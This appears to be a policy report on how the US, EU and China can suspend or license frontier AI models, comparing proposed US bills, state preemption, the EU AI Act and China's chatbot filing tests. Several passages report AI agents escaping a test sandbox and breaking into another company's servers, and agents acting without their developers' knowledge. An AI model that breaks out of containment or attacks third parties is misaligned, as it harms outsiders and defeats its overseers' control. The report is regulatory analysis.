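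The threat of suspension can work even if suspension isn't very likely. Suppose that a review delays a launch by ten days, and that a day of suspension costs a company five times as much as a day of delay, because customers have already built the model into their products. An 18-day suspension then costs as much as 90 days of delay. The company will submit its model for review if refusing would raise the chance of such a suspension by more than about 11 percentage points.

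The review is therefore close to compulsory for an American company with a model that is very good at hacking. It is still weaker than the FDA's approval of medicines, because an AI developer that hears nothing from the government may legally release its model. A favourable review also doesn't guarantee that a model can stay available. The government helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and ordered the model's withdrawal three days after it.

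### Secret criteria and no appeal

The Fable 5 order is strong evidence that a government can stop a commercial model quickly without a new law. Proposals that assume years of legislation must come first need to account for this. But the order worked because Anthropic controlled the models and obeyed immediately. Lutnick's letter could not have recalled already downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

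There are good reasons to keep part of the process secret. A published threshold could reveal to a hostile state the attacks that the US government finds hardest to resist, and developers could train their models to do well on published tests without making them safer. But these reasons don't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how a company can dispute it. Schools keep exam questions secret and still publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. The White House has not classified the framework itself, so it is hard to argue that publishing it would seriously damage national security.

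Unpublished rules also make it easier to reward and punish companies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations with access to Mythos 5 "at any time", and officials approved GPT-5.6's first customers one by one. Businesses on such a list get a better tool than their competitors for weeks, so those hoping to be on the next one have a reason not to criticise the officials who draw it up, even if nobody asks them to keep quiet. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out when companies previewed the framework, and that a coalition of groups from left and right wants the framework published.

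Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) gives the full text. Their most useful question was whether other models on the market had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. If those models had it and the department hadn't tested them, restricting Anthropic alone was arbitrary, whatever officials thought of the company. Kessler defended the department's flexibility in July, saying he didn't believe more regulation "equates to more national security".

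Arbitrary orders can also leave the government less informed. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with officials. Anthropic has promised to report serious new ways to bypass its safeguards. But a company that could lose its main product within 90 minutes of such a report has more to fear than a pilot who reports a mistake to NASA, and it will be tempted to describe the problem as minor.

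The government's own experts could provide some protection against political decisions, but their position has weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) found in November that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more influence and money, but it also makes it harder for the staff to contradict the president's advisers.

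Anthropic's statement of 12 June supports the government having the power to stop a model, provided that the process is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The terms on which the controls ended did not meet that standard. As Spencer Fane notes, Lutnick's letter of 30 June sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

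Appeals have drawbacks too. Makena, for example, stayed on sale while its maker contested the FDA's decision. But sales could stop during an appeal. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately and have the order expire after, say, seven days unless they persuaded a judge to extend it. US judges already examine classified evidence in closed proceedings, so officials could explain the danger without making the evidence public. Under such a rule, Commerce could still have shut down Fable 5 on 12 June, but it would have had to justify the order to a judge by 19 June to keep it in force.

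## The bills before the US Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but members had drafted four bills that would let officials stop a dangerous model without relying on export law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would have government evaluators work inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the government order a company to slow or shut down a system.

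### What each bill would do

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*, developers would need approval from a new regulator in the Commerce Department before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. They think this would in effect formalise the reviews the Trump administration already carries out. The example of the two racing companies illustrates Schiff's objection to voluntary rules, which is reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

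The SAFE AI Act would involve the government much earlier, with evaluators testing a model before the developer used it internally and again before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

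The FRONTIER Act has two versions. Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and published a summary of her changes in November. The July version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by their revenue and spending on AI over the previous three years. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, must publish a safety framework and hire an outsider each year to check that it complies. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, must also have a federally licensed verifier judge whether its precautions are good enough.

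A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to look for problems. But the government would set no binding safety standards for the models themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would add disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement and expand incident reporting.

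The Kill Switch Act is much narrower. Companies would have to keep the ability to slow or stop their systems and report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that excludes new models, which have no earnings for that year. Claude Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the government suspended it, so the bill might not have covered it unless the law treated it as an update of an older system.

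| | MONITOR | SAFE AI | FRONTIER (July figures) | Kill Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| Decision point | Release | Development, internal use and release | Development or release, in an emergency | After an incident with a system already on offer |
| Who tests | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators | Independent verifiers | Nobody; Lieu is drafting a separate testing bill |
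| Coverage threshold | Advanced models | Frontier models | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Over $100 million of training computation and $500 million of earnings |
| Penalty | No release without a licence | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm | Up to $10 million per violation per day under the emergency power | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order |
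| Timing | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Frameworks and audits after a year | Rules due within 90 days |

FRONTIER's emergency power would also fix much of what was wrong with the Fable 5 order. According to the July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer could demand a quick hearing where the Commerce Secretary would have to justify the suspension, and the developer could then go to court. No federal official could use any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Commerce couldn't send another export letter on those grounds.

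Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to license companies as well as their products. Under her National AI Charter Act, an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller companies would need one from a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown directly. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Companies could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both, which would be a serious problem for Amazon and Google. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is a framework that has not been introduced as a bill, and that it does not define "AI company".

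### If an unreleased model escapes from a test

An unreleased model could break into another company's servers while its developer is testing its hacking skills, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that breach, but their bill would not have applied to it. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses). Excluding tests makes some sense, because a developer that had to report every successful attack in a sandbox would flood the department with reports and might test less. But Congress could limit the exclusion to incidents that stay inside the test.

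MONITOR's licence would not have applied either, because the developer wasn't trying to release the model.

The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because its July text counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a "critical safety incident", with no exception for tests. The developer would therefore probably have had to report the break-in. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company might argue that it could have switched the model off at any time. The safety framework must also cover decisions to use a model internally. The emergency power, however, applies only if there is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Stealing four code repositories falls far short of that, though officials could argue that the same agents might have gone on to do much worse.

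SAFE would have applied most fully. Government evaluators inside the company could have seen the early alarms and recognised what they meant, even if the staff on call did not. However, such a test comes before internal use, and the evaluators might have wanted it to go ahead because they needed the results. The liability clause fits the case best, because the company whose servers the model attacked could claim compensation even though nobody at the developer intended the attack.

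### Should a federal law override the states?

Congress has argued about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, for longer than it has argued about licences. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. An attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

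Obernolte and Trahan then tried narrower versions. Their June 2026 draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use AI. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision overrides only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. MONITOR and SAFE also leave stronger state laws in place.

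A federal law that overrides only weaker state laws sets a floor, while one that also overrides stricter state laws sets a ceiling. Illinois, for example, will require annual audits from 2028. If Congress required an audit every two years, the Illinois rule would remain in force under a federal floor but not under a ceiling.

Supporters of a ceiling want developers to face one set of rules. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Representative Erin Houchin warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws". A ceiling can also be defended on democratic grounds. A developer that sells the same model everywhere may find it easiest to follow the strictest state's rules nationwide, so California's legislature could end up making policy for Texans, who have no vote there.

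Opponents of a federal ceiling don't trust Congress to write good rules or keep them current. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says state legislators have been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. Recent history supports him, since Illinois has passed a law on AI audits and Congress has not. A ceiling would also spread a federal mistake across the whole country, much as mutual recognition spread the FAA's error about the 737 MAX. But a demanding federal law could protect Americans better than strict rules in a few states, particularly if those states lack the experts to enforce them.

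Lieu's position shows how the argument over state AI rules has moved. In December 2025 he said federal rules could displace state ones once Congress had set a "reasonable standard". He now says he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. In November he asked the industry whether it would prefer regulation by the federal government or by 50 states. If federal standards are only a minimum, it may be regulated by both.

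A federal floor can also be hard to apply. Suppose federal law requires two audits a year and keeps the reports confidential, while a state requires one audit and publishes a summary. Each law is stricter in one respect. Courts would have to compare them provision by provision unless Congress listed the state laws it meant to override.

Congress could still limit how far states can regulate AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. They had not published any text.

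### What the heads of three AI companies want

Within five weeks in the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026) finds in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that the three largely agree. All three want independent outsiders to test the most powerful models before release. They also want a single body, under US leadership, to set standards, certify that companies comply and restrict access to models it judges too dangerous.

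They disagree about how much of that power the federal government should hold. Amodei wants an "FAA for AI", a federal agency that could block the release of an AI system.

The bill that Anthropic privately sent to Congress in the autumn is more cautious. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, citing Politico, reports that Commerce officials would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, even if they thought it posed an imminent danger. The danger would have to exceed the same limits as in the July FRONTIER text, $1 billion of damage or 50 people killed or badly hurt, and arise from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

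Anthropic understandably wanted a judge involved, having recently lost its main product for 18 days without a hearing. But the FAA did not need a judge's permission to ground the 737 MAX. Officials who must first prove an imminent catastrophe may be unable to stop a model that only looks alarming. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage. An emergency order followed by a hearing, as in FRONTIER, would let officials act first while still protecting the company.

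Amodei's outline of 30 November goes further than that draft by proposing a limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes the outline as more detailed and more explicit about limits than the proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Can officials enforce these rules?

Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement would work without a clear definition. Engineers already use AI to write code for training new models, and it is unclear whether self-improvement has begun if an AI agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results. Lorica, who is generally cautious about new regulation, therefore isn't sure what a ban would prohibit.

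SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities would be hard to enforce, because a developer and a regulator could use different tests and disagree about how much a model had improved. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce, since an inspector can count chips and computing time, but developers could still make faster progress by finding better methods. Rep. Sara Jacobs' answer is that the bill "is built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). CAISI could revise a poor definition without waiting for Congress, though it would then have a great deal of discretion.

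A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligence", meaning AI that exceeds human abilities in most functions or could threaten humanity. Executives could face decades in prison. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when a model had become too capable across too many fields. With penalties that severe, courts would probably insist on a precise threshold.

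Precise definitions can fail too. FRONTIER's compute threshold is easy to measure, but under the July text officials can raise it but not lower it. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years and would no longer be covered by the law, although it would be just as dangerous.

The July text also defines acceptable precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is expected to bring $100 billion of benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster, it passes this test as long as the chance of disaster is below 10 per cent. Few people would board an aircraft with a nearly 10 per cent chance of crashing, and many of the people a model puts at risk might get none of its benefits. Verifiers would also have to estimate the chance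 of disaster with almost no data.

SAFE's slow timetable is another weakness. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most duties would begin in September 2028. Amodei's September warning about swarms of agents covered only the next six to twelve months. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but without evaluators in place, officials would have to rely on what the company or its rivals told them, as they did with Fable 5. CAISI needs time to write standards and hire people, but incident reporting needs few standards or staff and could start sooner. The July version of FRONTIER gives officials 180 days to write its main rules.

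Lorica also expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. MONITOR and FRONTIER would use private verifiers to avoid this, but that brings back the problem of auditors who depend on their clients. SAFE would require more government experts, but perhaps not very many. METR has six people inside Anthropic. If the government put six evaluators in each of six companies and paid each of them $500,000 a year, far above normal federal salaries, it would spend $18 million a year. That is more than CAISI's current budget of $10 million, but the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have authorised $100 million a year for the centre. Congress could afford the evaluators if it allowed salaries that high, though persuading them to leave the companies might be harder.

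### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Regulation can make it harder for new companies to compete. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $5 billion spends 0.4 per cent of its revenue on it, while one with $100 million spends 20 per cent. A licence also adds delay, during which an established company can keep selling its older models but a newcomer with a single model earns nothing. The largest developers may therefore support a licence partly because it would hurt their challengers more, even if they also fear the risks.

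Sponsors reply that their bills target very few companies. In *Franklin Celebrates Introduction Of Frontier Act To Advance American AI Leadership*, the Office of Rep. Scott Franklin says FRONTIER would preserve the ability of start-ups and smaller innovators to compete. The thresholds mostly support this, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI is not a small business. But Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that the basic transparency duties apply to every frontier developer regardless of size. The July text counts both a model's original training and later changes, so a small firm that adapts another developer's open-weight frontier model might also qualify as a frontier developer.

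Exempting small companies is safe only while they can't build dangerous models. If training keeps getting cheaper, Congress will have to either burden more newcomers with regulation or leave a larger number of dangerous models unregulated.

Jayapal's charter would create a much higher barrier. Once investors valued a start-up at $1 billion, which can happen before it sells anything, it would need to win a vote in Congress against rivals with far more lobbyists. Her proposal would also break up the combinations of chips, cloud services and AI models that make the largest companies hard to challenge, so its overall effect on competition is difficult to judge.

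### The bills after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

- **MONITOR** had only just reached the Senate when December began, and it has no Republican sponsor.
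- **SAFE** was still a discussion draft. Beyer said he and his colleagues were seeking comments on the text. Maloy is a Republican, which makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.
- **FRONTIER** was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in its July form. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, but he had not signed on to Trahan's changes.
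- **The Kill Switch Act** was before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before January, when he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

Democrats can pass a bill in the new House without Republican help. In the Senate, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. President Trump has resisted rules that might slow the industry. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

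Lawmakers had also not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones, or whether the Senate should create a committee for AI, Associated Press reported on 4 December. The committee question matters because responsibility for AI is scattered. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill. Some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

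## Standing state regimes in the European Union and China

While Congress debated whether officials should be able to block an AI model, the European Union and China already had laws that allowed it. China checks chatbots before the public can use them, mainly for politically unacceptable answers. The EU's rules for the most powerful models address large-scale harm, but companies can release those models without prior approval.

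### What the EU bans, and what it has postponed

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI outright. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques that cause serious harm
- exploiting weaknesses such as age, disability or poverty
- social scoring, which means treating people badly because of unrelated or trivial behaviour
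- predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile alone
- scraping faces from the internet indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- reading people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with some exceptions

On 2 December 2026 the EU added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). None of the EU's ten bans depends on how capable a model is, so a company may sell a model that can break into a hospital's computers as long as the company follows the other rules.

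The act treats another group of uses as "high-risk", including recruitment, credit scoring, policing and border control, as well as AI inside products such as medical devices and vehicles. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets the act's requirements, although in many cases the provider can do the assessment itself. This is the part of the act closest to the approval of medicines. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed its start by 16 months to December 2027 for standalone systems, and by 12 months to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

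The Commission, the EU's executive, wanted these duties to start only after it had confirmed that technical standards were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and the member states' governments insisted on fixed dates. Companies now know when they must comply, but the standards may not be finished by then. The omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models in force.

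### General-purpose models: notification without approval

A general-purpose model can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer must document how the model was built, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

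The act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Illinois law. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The risks include help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026).

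A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its training suggests, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the act contains no approval step, so the developer doesn't have to wait for permission to release the model.

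Most large developers show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Although the code is voluntary, Meta must still convince the Commission that it meets its legal duties in some other way.

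Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* page uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, while Illinois can demand at most $3 million for a single violation.

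The Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding if the developer offers them during talks about a systemic risk, whereas the White House accord was not legally binding.

### Why training computation is an imperfect threshold

Before training starts, a model has no abilities to test, but its developer can estimate how much computation the training will need. A count of arithmetic operations is also hard to dispute. These are good reasons to use computation to decide which models deserve attention, but they don't make it a good measure of danger. The act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, calls computation only one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

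LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) identifies three developments that weaken the compute threshold. Better methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. Distillation transfers much of a large model's ability to a small one using a fraction of the compute. Reinforcement learning can add skills that one would not predict from the size of the original training run.

The rule on altered models leaves another gap. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and someone uses another 10²² to remove its safeguards. That is about 0.03 per cent of the original computation, yet it could matter more to public safety than a much larger update that improved the model's French. The threshold also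 doesn't account for how many copies run at once. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and they were presumably more dangerous together than any one would have been alone.

The Commission can partly compensate by moving the threshold up or down, which the July version of the FRONTIER Act would not have allowed. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the current figure as under review. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of 60 independent scientists. But someone must first notice that the model is unusually capable, which may happen only after its release.

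### What the Commission did with its new powers

The AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training material.

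In September, a journalist asked the European Commission what it could do about OpenAI's runaway agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed since, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (Diário de Notícias).

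The act obliges OpenAI and Anthropic to report serious incidents, and both had reported some. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said Brussels had learned of others from the press and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Companies can't report incidents they don't know about, so the duty works only if developers must also monitor their agents well enough to notice them.

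OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information". It had not fined any developer under the rules for general-purpose models or taken a model off the market.

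The Commission has been much slower than the US Commerce Department, which took Claude Fable 5 off the market within hours. In its defence, nobody has shown that the models now on sale in Europe are as dangerous as the July tests, and its questions should produce a better record than a few phone calls with a chief executive. It is also short of staff, and its AI Office was adding only 38 people when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

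Politics may slow enforcement further, since most of the developers the EU might punish are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaign group, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, developers may so far have concluded that the Commission will send several letters before taking any other action.

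### Does the AI Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers disagree over whether the AI Act covers the summer's incidents. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and OpenAI was testing a prototype that it did not intend to release. If the exclusion covers that testing, the Commission has no more power over the Hugging Face breach than MONITOR's licence would have given American officials.

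The Commission's best argument that the AI Act applies before a model's release is Article 55, which requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that "may stem from the development" of such models, as well as from their sale or use (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. But the duty applies to companies that put systemic-risk models on the EU market, so a court might apply it only to the development of models that eventually go on sale.

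Internal use can also bring a model under the act. The Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product it sells to others. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also denies systemic-risk models the usual exception for purely internal use, at least when the developer has built them into a system that it sells or puts into service. An unreleased model that a company relied on to write its chatbot's code might therefore be covered, but a prototype that it only tested probably wouldn't be.

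The exclusion also doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but the act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory. It would be odd if a test lost its exemption only because the sandbox failed to contain the agents. The timing also helps OpenAI, since the breach happened in July and the Commission could not impose fines until August. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions, and it could take years. The EU could amend the act sooner to say that the exclusion ends when a test affects outsiders.

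### How China checks a chatbot before the public can use it

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven government bodies issued in 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for any public service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. Article 2 exempts companies and researchers that don't offer their systems to the public in mainland China, so the rules don't apply to training or internal use.

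China's filing process works much like licensing, although its Chinese name, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. A company that launches a service without clearance risks an order to suspend it. To get clearance, the company first tests the service itself, or pays an assessor to do so, and sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Officials there examine the documents and try out the model, then pass the case to the national office for a final decision.

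The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba with batches of questions, many about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou company said the company had failed the first time without learning exactly why, and that the whole process had taken months.

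A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what a company must test. It was the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025. In the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the main requirements are:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
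|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Under the requirement in the last row, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive. The questions that a model should answer must include some about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

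By the end of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had accepted filings for 748 generative AI services. Another 435 applications had gone through a simpler registration because they relied on a model that had already been cleared. These numbers weaken the claim that any check before release would halt an AI industry. The regulator publishes only the successes, so the numbers don't show how many services it refused or how many companies gave up.

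### Political content and catastrophic risk

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The group with the strictest testing requirements covers violations of "core socialist values", including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and damage to the country's image, but also terrorism, violence and obscenity. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

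The document also tells providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and the use of AI to write malicious software or make biological and chemical weapons. But it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. In September 2025, Chinese experts working under the regulator's guidance published version 2.0 of an AI safety framework. The framework discusses loss of control and weapons in more detail, but companies don't have to follow it.

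The pass marks show that the system is meant to control political content. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. A government may be able to tolerate that rate for politically embarrassing answers, since it can remove them later and punish whoever spread them. The same rate would be reckless for instructions on making a virus, because one correct answer could be enough for someone to make it. China has shown that it can hold back a service until officials have checked it, so it could add tests for catastrophic risks without building a new procedure, but the tests would cover only public services.

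If a state uses AI licences to control political speech, foreigners may suspect political motives when it refuses a model on safety grounds. The EU's list of systemic risks could raise some of the same suspicion, because "harmful manipulation" could cover much ordinary political persuasion. A law limited to a few physical and technical dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks, would be harder to use against critics.

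### How far a national decision reaches

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can therefore fine a Californian developer, but it has no inspectors who could enter the developer's data centre and stop a training run. Its influence depends on how much the developer sells in Europe, so it has little over one that sells nothing there. The developer's home government has far more power, as the US government showed when it cut off Fable 5's users around the world.

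Open-weight models are even harder to keep out. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the parameters of its R1 model ten days earlier, so Italians could still download it and run it on their own machines without sending data to China. Running it locally largely addressed the authority's privacy concern, but would not have helped if the authority had considered the model itself dangerous.

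China's controls can be removed from models that are downloaded abroad. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Others can remove a downloaded model's protections against misuse in much the same way.

The AI Act does not exempt open-weight models with systemic risk from its safety duties, and the Commission can order a developer to withdraw one. European companies would then have to stop selling it, but criminals could keep their copies.

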